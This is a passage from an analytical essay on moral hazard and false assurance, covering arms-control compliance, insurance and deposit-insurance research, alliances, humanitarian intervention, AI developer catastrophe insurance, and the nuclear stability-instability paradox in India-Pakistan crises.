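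The best evidence of lulling comes from budgets. In 1979 Britain closed its military laboratory for defence against germ weapons at Porton Down and handed the buildings to the public health service. Ministers were short of money, but the worldwide ban must have made the decision easier to defend. American spending on such defences was also small in the 1970s, and it increased several times over in the 1980s as suspicion grew. Even so, when the United States went to war with Iraq in 1991, it vaccinated only about 150,000 of its nearly 700,000 troops against anthrax, partly because it had too little vaccine. By then its government had been accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the ban for years, so the shortage came from the low priority given to germ weapons, not from trust in a treaty.

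The convention may therefore have made some Western governments slightly more complacent, for perhaps five or ten years, about defences that already had few supporters. It did not reassure the people breaking it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

Outside experts may have been easier to reassure than governments. According to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Reagan White House listed seven alleged Soviet violations of arms agreements in 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986. In a 1988 study, Gloria Duffy and her colleagues judged all but one of these to be inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant. Yet the lists included the germ weapons and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. The authorities in Moscow later admitted to both, so Duffy's team must have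 set aside at least one real violation.

### What cheating can and cannot prove

Recent critics rely heavily on such violations. Michaela Dodge argues that the United States keeps to the letter and even the "spirit" of its treaties, while hostile governments ignore theirs whenever they become inconvenient. She concludes that the country would probably be safer without arms control as Washington has practised it. A speaker in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings September 2025* (2025) blames decades of arms control for the lack of credible short-range nuclear weapons, adequate missile defences and the factories to produce more. The complaint has changed little since 1979, when the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* called the Nixon administration's hopes of slowing the Soviet build-up "nothing more than optimistic sentiments".

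Most of this evidence is about Soviet and Russian conduct. It can show that Moscow broke its promises, but not that other governments neglected their own defences because they trusted those promises. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a critic of SALT, made a similar point in the Reagan years, when he complained that quarrels over Soviet violations distracted from the real issue, the state of America's own forces after two decades of arms control.

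Trachtenberg concedes much on this issue, though he had every reason to look for lulling. He writes that the agreements "did not lead to reduced military expenditures" and that presidents presented several of them as requiring new nuclear programmes. He means this as a criticism, since supporters had promised savings, but it is also close to what Carnesale and Haass found.

Trachtenberg adds that the United States often failed to modernise the weapons it kept. This happened mainly after the Cold War, and Dodge herself dates the delays to "as soon as the Cold War ended". The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) quotes a 2008 Pentagon review that found a widespread loss of interest in nuclear deterrence in the defence department. The review is good evidence that attention faded, but the Soviet collapse in 1991 would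 have made officials less interested in nuclear weapons whatever treaties the United States had signed.

Dodge's account of nuclear testing has the same problem of timing. The last American test was in September 1992, and Congress imposed a moratorium that autumn, before the comprehensive test ban existed. Dodge wrongly writes that the United States stopped testing after Bill Clinton signed the ban, which he did in 1996. The treaty may have helped to prolong the pause, and Dodge fairly complains that the United States still observes a ban that its Senate rejected in 1999. If Russia and China have been testing in secret, that restraint puts the United States at a disadvantage. But the disadvantage comes from keeping a rule that others break, and it would be the same if the government knew they were breaking it.

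Her argument that governments play down violations of treaties they have signed, as the Admiralty did with the *Bismarck*, is harder to dismiss. The Reagan administration did the opposite, publicising every violation it could find, including some doubtful ones. The Obama administration fits her argument better. Russia began testing a missile that broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons in about 2008, and American officials were seriously concerned by the end of 2011, but the administration did not publicly accuse Russia until July 2014. For most of that time officials were not deceived, but voters and many members of Congress could easily have been, because they had only the treaty to go by.

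Dodge wants presidents to play down signing ceremonies and wants Congress, before approving an agreement, to demand a list of likely violations and the consequences for each. The Chiefs' safeguards of 1963 had a similar purpose, but they committed the United States to keep up its own efforts whether or not the other side cheated.

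## How shared losses weaken care

During the Cold War, a government that neglected its defences because of a treaty would have suffered the consequences itself. Other arrangements pass part of a loss to someone else. An insurer pays for a burnt workshop, an ally sends troops, or a government repays the customers of a failed bank. People with this backing may take less care even if they fully understand the danger, which distinguishes moral hazard from risk compensation. Drivers with better brakes take more risk because they think a crash has become less likely. The owner of an insured workshop correctly expects a fire to cost her less, even though insurance does nothing to prevent one.

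### How insurance changes care

The modern theory began with health care. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, explained the peculiarities of the medical industry as adaptations to uncertainty about illness and treatment, and argued that governments should provide insurance where markets had failed to. The economist Mark Pauly replied in 1968 with a short comment that Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* ranks among the most influential articles in health economics. Pauly pointed out that fully insured patients pay nothing for another visit to the doctor, so they will go more often. He saw this as an ordinary response to a price, not an immoral one. The extra use meant that some insurance could cost more than it was worth.

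Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced the problem to the insurer's inability to observe how much care its customers take. An insurer with that information would pay only customers who had taken enough care. Without it, the insurer has to leave part of the loss with customers to give them a reason to be careful.

Suppose a fire in the workshop would cost 20. Taking care *e* costs the owner *e*²/2 and lowers the chance of a fire to 0.5 − 0.1*e*. If an insurer covers a share α of the loss, she chooses the *e* that minimises

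*e*²/2 + 20(1 − α)(0.5 − 0.1*e*)

An extra unit of care costs her *e* and saves her 2(1 − α), so her best choice is *e* = 2(1 − α).

| Share covered (α) | Care (*e*) | Chance of fire | Cost of care plus expected fire damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Half | 1 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| All | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |

With half the loss covered, she takes half as much care and the chance of a fire rises from 0.3 to 0.4, even though she hasn't misjudged anything. The last column includes the damage the insurer pays for, which she ignores when she decides how careful to be. Insuring half the loss may still be worth the extra 0.5 if losing 20 at once would ruin her.

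A deductible, the amount of any loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, preserves some of her reason to be careful. With a deductible of 10, she has as much at stake as with half cover and takes the same care. But if a fire could also cost 200, she would pay 100 of that with half cover and still only 10 with the deductible. Holmstrom showed that when care makes accidents less likely, the best insurance policy includes a deductible.

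Monitoring can achieve more. Suppose the insurer offers full cover on condition that *e* is at least 2, investigates one claim in four, and refuses to pay if it finds less care than that. An owner who takes less care can expect to lose at least about 2.4, counting both care and refused claims. Meeting the condition costs her only 2, so she does, and the chance of a fire stays at 0.3. Holmstrom proved more generally that any extra information about a customer's care, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. But the insurer has to act on what it learns, because the owner would take no care if it investigated claims and then paid them all.

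The owner may also wrongly expect the insurer to pay in full. If it then refuses, she will have taken no care and will bear an expected loss of 10. If she had known she was uninsured, she would have expected to lose 8, including the cost of her care. False assurance about a rescue therefore leaves her worse off than if nobody had offered her insurance.

### Patients and banks

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in 1974, is the best test of how patients respond. Researchers randomly assigned several thousand Americans to plans in which they paid nothing or 25, 50 or 95 per cent of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit. People with free care had bills about 45 per cent higher than people who paid 95 per cent. Their health was about the same on average, though free care did help poorer people with high blood pressure. More families turned down the plans that charged them,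 so selection may explain some of the difference in spending.

The experiment supports Pauly's prediction that people use more medical care when someone else pays. But it did not find that insurance made people careless about their health, since those with free care did no worse on smoking or weight. Even when an insurer pays the hospital bill, a patient who has a heart attack still suffers the harm to their health.

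A bank's owners keep the profits from risky loans, while depositors and other creditors bear much of the loss if the bank fails, so the owners have less reason to avoid risk. Worried depositors normally restrain a bank by demanding higher interest or withdrawing their money, but once a government guarantees their deposits, they have little reason to monitor the bank's risks. The guarantee also prevents panics, in which a rush of withdrawals can bring down a sound bank, so in theory it could make banks either safer or riskier.

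Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?*, compared 4,109 banks in 96 countries. They counted a country as insured if it had an explicit deposit insurance scheme and had repaid depositors in full the last time a bank failed. Their main measure of safety, the z-score, is roughly how far a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital, relative to how much those profits usually vary. From 2004 to 2006, z-scores were about 38 per cent lower in insured countries, after allowing for other differences between the banks and economies. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, they were about 25 per cent higher in insured countries.

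Anginer and colleagues concluded that the harm was larger overall. Their calculation may undervalue the insurance, because it gives equal weight to safety in calm years and in years when other banks are failing. Countries also chose their own schemes, and the researchers removed only some of the resulting selection effect by fixing the measure at 2003.

They then looked at supervisors' legal powers, such as the power to suspend a bank's dividends or replace its managers. They measured how far each bank's shares fell on the stock market's worst days. Before the crisis, deposit insurance made those falls about 0.6 percentage points larger in countries with weak supervision, but had no significant effect in countries with strong supervision. That contrast is uncertain, because the estimate for strong supervision is so imprecise that the effect there could also be 0.6 points. The gap is much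 clearer for schemes that covered every deposit in full, but these account for only about 2 per cent of the observations. Still, the pattern is what Holmstrom's theory predicts, since supervisors take over the monitoring that depositors have given up and can act on what they find.

### Whether alliances embolden the protected ally

Alliances are the closest thing to insurance between states, because one government promises to share another's losses in war. The protected ally might respond by spending less on its own defence or by provoking more conflicts.

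Some evidence suggests that allies spend less on defence. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found that NATO's larger members devoted a bigger share of their income to defence than its smaller ones, as one would expect if small countries were relying on large ones. However, commitments outside Europe explain part of the United States' spending.

The most famous case of an emboldened ally is Austria-Hungary, which attacked Serbia in July 1914 after Germany promised its support. But German leaders knew roughly what their ally intended and urged it on, so the case differs from ordinary moral hazard, in which an insurer fails to notice a customer's carelessness. Broader studies have found little evidence that alliances often embolden their members. Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds, who examined disputes from 1816 to 2001, found that states with defence pacts were less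 likely to be attacked and no more likely to start disputes themselves. Michael Beckley found only five American military disputes from 1948 to 2010 in which an alliance had helped to draw the United States in.

These findings may partly reflect a selection effect, since governments avoid making promises to reckless neighbours. They also attach conditions to their promises, and most defence pacts apply only if the ally is attacked. When the United States promised to defend Taiwan in 1954, it obtained a written understanding that Taiwan would not use force without American agreement, except in self-defence. Like the heart attack patient, an ally also bears much of the loss whatever its protector does, because the war may be fought in its own cities.

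### Rebels who expect a rescue

In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), Kuperman argues that the prospect of foreign help encourages rebellions that end in massacres. By his account, most mass killing by governments is retaliation against a group whose members have taken up arms. Foreign intervention to protect civilians sometimes helps rebels win, but it usually comes too late or is too weak to prevent the retaliation. Kuperman compares intervention to an imperfect insurance policy. Some rebels are irresponsible, like a driver who parks an insured car in an unsafe street. Others commit something closer to fraud, provoking attacks on their own people to bring in outsiders.

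His evidence comes from interviews with at least a dozen leaders on each rebel side in Bosnia and Kosovo. In early 1992, Bosnia's Muslim leaders twice accepted and then rejected a European plan to divide the republic into ethnic cantons before it left Yugoslavia. They declared independence even though they expected Serb forces to attack and knew they could not defend themselves. About 100,000 people died in the war that followed. In Kosovo, Albanians avoided armed rebellion for most of the 1990s despite harsh treatment by Serbia, but fought in 1998. Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator, told an interviewer that "the more civilians were killed, the chances of international intervention became bigger".

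This is unusually direct evidence of what leaders expected, and Kuperman checked it against press reports from the time and interviews with their opponents. But people who won with foreign help may later exaggerate how much they had planned on it. Two cases also can't show how often the threat of intervention stops a government from killing civilians. Kuperman accepts that intervention has saved thousands of lives and may have deterred other violence.

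The comparison with insurance is loose in one respect, because the prospect of NATO intervention mainly improved the Kosovo rebels' chance of winning. That makes it more like a subsidy for rebellion than compensation for a loss. Rebel leaders said they had no regrets, because the retaliation had done less harm than they expected. Albanian villagers suffered much of that harm, and would have done so even without NATO.

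A rebellion is also easier to observe than a customer's carelessness. Outsiders can often see who started the fighting, and could announce that they won't help rebels who provoke it. NATO governments tried this in 1998, when they said they would not become the air force of the Kosovo Liberation Army. The rebels correctly expected that pictures of suffering civilians would force NATO to abandon this exclusion clause. Kuperman's main remedy depends on a similar clause, under which outsiders would refuse to help rebels unless a government's retaliation was grossly disproportionate. He concedes that rebels might not believe outsiders would refuse.

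Another objection is that a government facing rebellion can also see the threat of intervention and should offer its opponents more, so the threat might change the terms of a settlement without making war more likely. Kuperman replies that governments may misjudge the threat, that leaders may have personal reasons to fight, and that a government may want to deter other groups from rebelling.

Formal models suggest that the effects of intervention depend largely on how outsiders intervene. Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, find that intervention can reduce the harm conflict does to people if the outsider is strong and neutral enough. In the model in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, interventions that only make war less destructive for everyone also make it more likely. Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, argues that the theory should include the likelihood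 of genocidal violence, because people who expect a massacre whether or not they rebel have little reason to be cautious even without the prospect of intervention. Kuperman considered this explanation for Bosnia but rejected it because most of the Muslim officials he interviewed had not expected such violence if Bosnia stayed in Yugoslavia.

Kuperman also argues that weak peacekeeping forces in Rwanda and at Srebrenica were worse than none, because they gave threatened people "a false sense of security", so that they lowered their guard and died in greater numbers. He offers much less evidence for this than for his claims about rebel leaders. At Srebrenica, the United Nations declared the town a safe area in 1993 and collected some of its defenders' weapons, then failed to protect it in 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys. The townspeople were like an owner whose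 insurer refuses to pay. But they were already surrounded and had few other ways to protect themselves, and the peacekeepers may have delayed the town's fall by two years.

### When an agreement insures anyone

An agreement creates moral hazard in the strict sense only if it shifts part of a loss away from those who could prevent it, for example by promising rescue or compensation, or by sharing liability. Most weak agreements don't do this. The understanding between Trump and Xi about human control of military decisions promises neither government any help if its own systems start a clash. A hotline might make a war less likely, but it would not cover either side's losses if one broke out, so any recklessness it encouraged would be risk compensation rather than moral hazard.

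In the workshop example, such agreements do not change α. It may already be above zero, because a nuclear war would also harm countries that had no part in starting it, but signing a vague text does not shift any more of the loss onto them. Some treaties even move losses back to the party that causes them. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars.

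The text of an agreement does not always show all the help people expect. The rebels in Kosovo, for example, had no written promise from NATO. A critic who says that a vague agreement creates moral hazard should therefore be able to name the expected rescuer and show that the agreement created that expectation.

### What real cover for AI would involve

Companies that develop AI can buy insurance against some of the harm they cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether this could make them more careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a stake in the answer. In the paper's terms, insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its policies create, and a net hazard effect when they don't. Besides using deductibles and inspections, insurers can charge riskier customers more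 or pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

Insurance only reduced care in the workshop example, where the owner could afford the whole loss, but it can increase care when she cannot. Suppose the fire would destroy neighbours' property worth 20 and she owns only 10. Bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of her debt, so she chooses a care level of 1 and the chance of a fire is 0.4. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Her neighbours are in effect insuring her without having agreed to it.

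Now suppose the law makes her buy full cover. If the insurer can see how careful she is and charges her the expected damage, each unit of care lowers her premium by 2. She chooses a care level of 2, and the chance of a fire falls to 0.3. If the insurer charges everyone the same and checks nothing, she takes no care and the chance rises to 0.5. Trout cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. Small oil and gas firms in Texas did less environmental damage after the state introduced an insurance requirement, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

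Insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the small losses that AI has caused so far, such as those from false answers or copyright claims, though insurers have begun to add exclusions. Catastrophes are less well covered, because policies usually exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limit the payment for any single claim. Trout estimates that even the largest companies cannot buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. So if AI developers are taking risks with catastrophes, it can't be because an insurer will pay for them.

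Developers may still take too little care because bankruptcy limits how much they would have to pay. Trout thought a $20 billion bill would not ruin Google or Microsoft but might ruin smaller developers. None of these companies could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars.

Trout wants the law to require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then pay part of the cost of a rival's disaster, so it would have a reason to care how the rival behaved. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned and that covered no one else, because no outsider would share the loss or have a reason to check on the developer.

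There are good reasons to doubt that insurers would do this well. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, have described insurers that underpriced risks to win business and settled for box-ticking. AI catastrophes would be especially hard to price because insurers have no past claims to learn from. Trout has suggested that the government charge developers risk-based premiums for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. These premiums would work as a tax on dangerous activity, and could do so even for the risk of human extinction, though nobody would be left to make a claim.

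## Whether nuclear stability encourages smaller conflicts

Governments may take more risk even when nobody has promised to share their losses, because they think the worst outcome has been ruled out. Two nuclear-armed rivals who are sure that neither will start a nuclear war might fight over a border more readily, since they expect the fighting to stay there. Political scientists use the term "stability–instability paradox" for the idea that rivals feel freer to fight on a smaller scale when all-out war is reliably deterred.

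Scholars usually credit the idea to a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who argued that a more stable nuclear balance would make smaller wars more likely. A balance is stable in this sense if a smaller war is unlikely to turn nuclear, usually because neither side could destroy the other's nuclear weapons by striking first. American strategists feared that under a stable balance the Soviet Union, whose army looked stronger than NATO's, might invade West Germany, because no US president would sacrifice American cities to save it.

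*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) describes how the United States responded by deliberately making the balance less stable. It stationed troops and short-range nuclear weapons where an invading army would run into them, and it planned limited nuclear strikes that a president might actually order. Kapur takes the absence of a Soviet attack as a sign that these measures worked, but a Soviet government that never meant to invade would explain it equally well.

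Robert Jervis restated the paradox in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) but ended up doubting it. According to *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021), he doubted it because an attacker could not be sure "the situation would remain under control".

### The paradox as a game

Suppose a government (the challenger) is considering seizing a strip of its neighbour's land. If it attacks, the neighbour (the defender) decides whether to fight only at the border or launch an all-out counter-attack. Both have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would reduce each side's payoff by 1,000.

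In a simple example, a border fight is worth 2 to the challenger, after allowing for the losses from fighting and the chance of defeat, while a nuclear war would set it back about 1,000. If the fight can't turn nuclear, the challenger attacks. If it has a chance q of turning nuclear, attacking is worth about 2 − 1,000q, so the challenger doesn't attack once q passes one in 500. Jervis's doubt is serious because no government could measure a risk that small, let alone rule it out.

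The result also depends on which side has the stronger army. Before counting nuclear risk, a border fight is worth 6 to the defender. An all-out counter-attack is worth 10 if the defender is stronger, and the challenger would lose far more than the land is worth. If the defender is weaker, the counter-attack would fail.

| Nuclear risk in a border fight | Nuclear risk in all-out war | Stronger challenger | Weaker challenger |
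|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Attacks | Stays at home, because the defender would counter-attack |
| 0.1% | 1% | Attacks | Attacks, because the defender fights only at the border |
| 0.5% | 5% | Stays at home | Stays at home |

As Snyder expected, the stronger challenger attacks when the nuclear risk is low. The weaker one attacks only if there is some nuclear risk. In the middle row, a 1 per cent risk reduces the value of the counter-attack to zero, while fighting at the border is still worth 5, so the defender does not counter-attack.

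In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) builds a fuller model of the same trade-off, in which using more force improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of nuclear war. He finds that a less stable nuclear balance makes large conflicts less likely and small ones more likely. Powell presents this as a formal version of the stability-instability paradox, but it reverses Snyder's explanation, since nuclear instability rather than stability now encourages small conflicts.

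Nuclear risk should deter small conflicts too if they are likely enough to turn nuclear. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models conventional wars between nuclear powers, in which any war can turn nuclear by accident and the chance grows the longer it lasts. As this danger rises, wars become rarer, sometimes because challengers are afraid to attack and sometimes because defenders give way. In the worked example, once the nuclear risk at the border passes 0.6 per cent, a defender would rather lose the land than fight for it, and a challenger who knows this can take it unopposed. Schram also finds that the wars that do occur may be more violent, because a state that fears a long war has a reason to use overwhelming force and finish quickly.

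Theory alone therefore can't settle whether nuclear stability leads to more small conflicts or fewer.

### What the statistical studies found

Most tests use a database of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states worldwide and found that when both had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply but the states took more risks in less intense disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

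Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller then reran his analysis with his own data and code. In a blog post about the work, they report a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons by a factor of several million (Bell and Miller, 2013). According to the published version, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015), the earlier result was that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Once Bell and Miller allowed for how often each pair had fought before both states had the bomb, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly more or less likely than other pairs to fight, either in wars or in lower-level conflicts.

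Controlling for past conflict removes an obvious selection effect. India and Pakistan had fought three wars before either had a nuclear arsenal, so without this control, conflict that stems from their older rivalry could be wrongly attributed to nuclear weapons.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one state had nuclear weapons, but the new disputes were mostly with countries that the nuclear state had not fought before. They concluded that the nuclear state's interests had widened, and that it was not relying on nuclear weapons to protect it while it attacked stronger enemies it had previously feared.

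*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015), an unpublished draft, compares only pairs of nuclear-armed states. It counts a pair as stable if each state had missiles, bombers or submarines that could reliably deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland. The data have one observation per pair per year from 1950 to 1992, for a total of 624 observations and 46 disputes. Stable pairs had a dispute in 10 per cent of years and unstable pairs in 4 per cent. After adjusting for distance, trade, democracy and military strength, Kroenig and Trager report that stability raised the probability of a dispute by 952 per cent.

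That figure describes a rise from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year for an imaginary pair that is otherwise average. The 0.5 per cent estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to 3.4 per cent. The draft is therefore decent evidence that stable pairs had more disputes, but weak on how many more.

Hostile states may also build long-range missiles because they expect to clash, in which case their hostility would explain both the stability and the disputes. To check this, Kroenig and Trager excluded the pairs of states whose arsenals had developed mainly in response to each other, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and the pattern remained. This weakens the objection, though the result rests on even fewer disputes.

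In *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox*, Early and Asal (2018) used their Nuclear Annihilation Threat Index to measure how far each nuclear state could threaten another's existence. Among nuclear pairs from 1950 to 2001, states that could pose such a threat were more willing to use force. But this ability did not protect them from attack. That is a problem for the paradox, because an arsenal that doesn't deter attacks may not do much to limit escalation either.

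Bailo and Goldsmith estimated how much three pairs of rivals would have fought if they had not both had nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, they built an artificial pair from a weighted average of other rival pairs, mostly Egypt and Israel (57 per cent) and Greece and Turkey (32 per cent). They chose the weights so that the artificial pair's record of conflict resembled the real one before 1990, the year they judge Pakistan became a nuclear power. After 1990, India and Pakistan fought clearly more than the artificial pair.

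They found no such increase for China and India after 1988. The United States and North Korea fought less after 2006 than their artificial counterpart, although under Powell's model trouble is most likely when a weak but determined state faces a strong one. The comparison for this pair covers only four years.

Bailo and Goldsmith object that India and Pakistan are famous in this debate because they seem to fit the theory. This is a good reason not to generalise from them, but it doesn't show that nuclear weapons made no difference there. A bigger problem is the uprising against Indian rule that began in Kashmir in the late 1980s, after years of rigged elections and other misrule. No mixture of Egypt, Israel, Greece and Turkey could reproduce that uprising, so the extra fighting after 1990 may be due to the uprising, nuclear weapons or both.

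### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the studies address different questions. Rauchhaus tested whether two states with nuclear weapons fight more than other pairs, as did Bell and Miller. Snyder's claim was about how secure those weapons are, so Kroenig and Trager's comparison is closer to it. However, a pair would count as stable under their measure if each side had a few vulnerable bombers within range, which is not what Snyder had in mind.

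The result also depends on which pairs of countries are compared. A worldwide sample gives Tanzania and Turkey the same weight as India and Pakistan, although the first pair has nothing to fight about and no prospect of nuclear weapons. Leaving such pairs out makes the comparison fairer but the sample tiny. Bailo and Goldsmith count only 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, and 25 of them, including Britain and France, had no conflict. On their scale from 0 to 6, India and Pakistan averaged 3.5 and no other nuclear pair averaged more than 1.1, so a single rivalry can decide the result.

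Most of these studies also leave out proxy wars, such as the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where the United States armed the rebels. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think this omission explains the mixed results. When they added proxy wars to the data, nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to take part in them. If the finding holds up, it is the best statistical support for the paradox so far. But several nuclear states are also great powers with clients around the world, and would probably have fought more proxy wars than a pair such as Tanzania and Turkey even without the bomb.

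The statistical evidence doesn't support a strong general rule that nuclear weapons cause small wars, but there are so few nuclear rivalries that a real effect in one or two of them could easily go undetected.

### India and Pakistan from 1999 to 2025

In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India took most of the summer to drive them out, and more than 1,000 people died. *Conditional restraint*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how India's cabinet forbade its forces to cross the line, even when the first counter-attacks were failing. In 1965, by contrast, India had responded to an attack on Kashmir by invading Pakistan at another part of the border.

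Kapur points out that Kargil doesn't fit Snyder's version of the paradox, though many scholars see it as an example. Pakistan was the weaker side, with about half as many combat aircraft as India. If nuclear war had been out of the question, India could have replied with a full invasion and probably won. Pakistan was relying on the danger of escalation, like the weaker challenger in the middle row of the table. Jalil Jilani, a senior Pakistani diplomat, told Kapur that since acquiring an open nuclear capability his country had "felt much less threatened" by India's army. He added that a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand", and that this risk deterred India and gave other governments a stake in the dispute.

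Kapur also interviewed Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister when Pakistan began arming rebels in Kashmir. She said Pakistan's ability to ward off an Indian attack "may have led to the conclusion" that a small insurgency could draw attention to Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith reply that she was out of office during the Kargil war, and that believing the bomb would deter India is not the same as being emboldened by it. Their criticism is fair for some of her remarks, but this one does connect the bomb with the insurgency, though only as a cautious guess made about 15 years later.

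Pakistan had other reasons for attacking at Kargil. Its generals expected the high ground to give them an advantage, and its leaders counted on foreign support that never came. Pakistan had also sent forces into Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, long before it had nuclear weapons, so it had been willing to take such risks without them.

India's restraint is just as hard to explain. V. P. Malik, who commanded its army at the time, said the government held back because it wanted international support. The political scientist Šumit Ganguly finds this implausible, because the public was angry, an election was coming and the government had few qualms about using force. He attributes the restraint to Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Tarapore, an Australian scholar, argues in *Conditional restraint* that Kargil is not a case of nuclear deterrence, and that the conditions behind India's restraint no longer apply.

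American pressure is another possible explanation. Arms Control Wonk's *Deterrence and Escalation Control* (2011) calls the United States the "essential crisis manager" in Kargil and three other crises between 1990 and 2008. But Washington took such an interest partly because it feared nuclear war, so its influence is not easy to separate from that of the weapons.

India has become less restrained since then. It threatened war after gunmen attacked its parliament in 2001 but didn't invade, and it did not respond militarily to the Mumbai attacks of 2008. In 2016 it sent soldiers across the Line of Control, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a target in undisputed Pakistani territory. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India fired missiles into Pakistan's most populous province. Each country then struck the other's military bases before a ceasefire on the fourth day.

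Kapur reports that after Kargil many Indian officials came to see Pakistan's nuclear threats as bluffs. One officer told him that Pakistan would not use its nuclear weapons "until it is half gone". This looks more like Snyder's original paradox, with the stronger state growing bolder.

Park (2026) argues in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* that both governments used force in the 2025 conflict because they were certain it would not lead to all-out war. But he also attributes their quick acceptance of mediation to "nuclear anxiety", and governments certain of this would have had little to be anxious about. He infers their confidence mainly from how limited the fighting was, but frightened governments would have limited it too. India's use of force could also be explained by its having more accurate weapons than in 1999 and voters who wanted retaliation.

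The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood doubts that escalation has a dependable limit. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, he writes that deterrence between the two countries is unstable and that they may need outside help to find a way out of a crisis. If he is right and Indian leaders believe such a limit exists, they are relying on false assurance.

### When the paradox could apply

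The stability-instability paradox applies only if leaders trust that fighting will not escalate past some limit, know roughly where that limit is, and have a reason to fight below it.

How much a challenger must trust nuclear stability depends on how strong the challenger is. A strong challenger has to believe that its attack will almost certainly not turn nuclear. A weak one has to believe this about the border fight, and also that its enemy is too afraid of nuclear war to respond with full force. Small changes in either belief could reverse the decision to attack.

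According to The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon*, Pakistan reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first if India conquers a significant part of its territory, inflicts significant losses on its forces, chokes off its economy or destabilises its politics. These terms are vague, probably on purpose. If Pakistan named an exact area, India could seize slightly less without risking a nuclear response.

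The theory is also vague about what counts as low-level conflict. In E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*, Bailo and Goldsmith complain that nobody has said where it ends and high-level conflict begins. Powell counts Kargil as low-level, although it killed enough people to meet the usual definition of a war. If any fight short of nuclear war can count as low-level, almost no evidence could refute the theory.

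Many pairs of nuclear-armed states have no motive to fight each other. Britain and France have no territorial dispute worth fighting over, so nuclear weapons don't embolden either to attack the other. Bailo and Goldsmith judge that China and India cared little about their border after the 1960s, which may be why they clashed so rarely in the period studied. But motives can return, and in 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought at the border with clubs and stones, and at least 24 died. Agreements between the two governments restrict the use of firearms near the border, which may have made the clash less deadly.

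Those agreements limited how the soldiers fought, but nuclear weapons limit how large a war between nuclear powers can become. In February 1999, shortly before the fighting at Kargil, India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration, in which they promised policies to prevent both nuclear and conventional conflict. Jilani and Bhutto credited the bomb, not such a promise, with holding India back. A weak agreement, whether about borders or military AI, could embolden a government in the same way only if its leaders believed the agreement itself had made a larger war very unlikely.

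## How weak measures can reduce demand for stronger ones

A weak agreement can do harm even if it doesn't encourage anyone to take more risks, because campaigners, voters or officials may stop pushing for a stronger one. Most of the research on this effect concerns companies that restrain themselves when a government might pass a law. Their promises resemble weak agreements because usually nobody outside the industry can enforce them.

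### When a voluntary measure stops a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can prevent a law by doing part of what it would require. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people do it only if the law would give them enough beyond what they already have.

Suppose campaigners value a strict law at 10, and a campaign that is sure to win costs them 7. They campaign and end up 3 better off. Now suppose the companies adopt a voluntary measure that the campaigners value at 4. The law would now add only 6, which is less than the 7 the campaign costs, so they stop campaigning.

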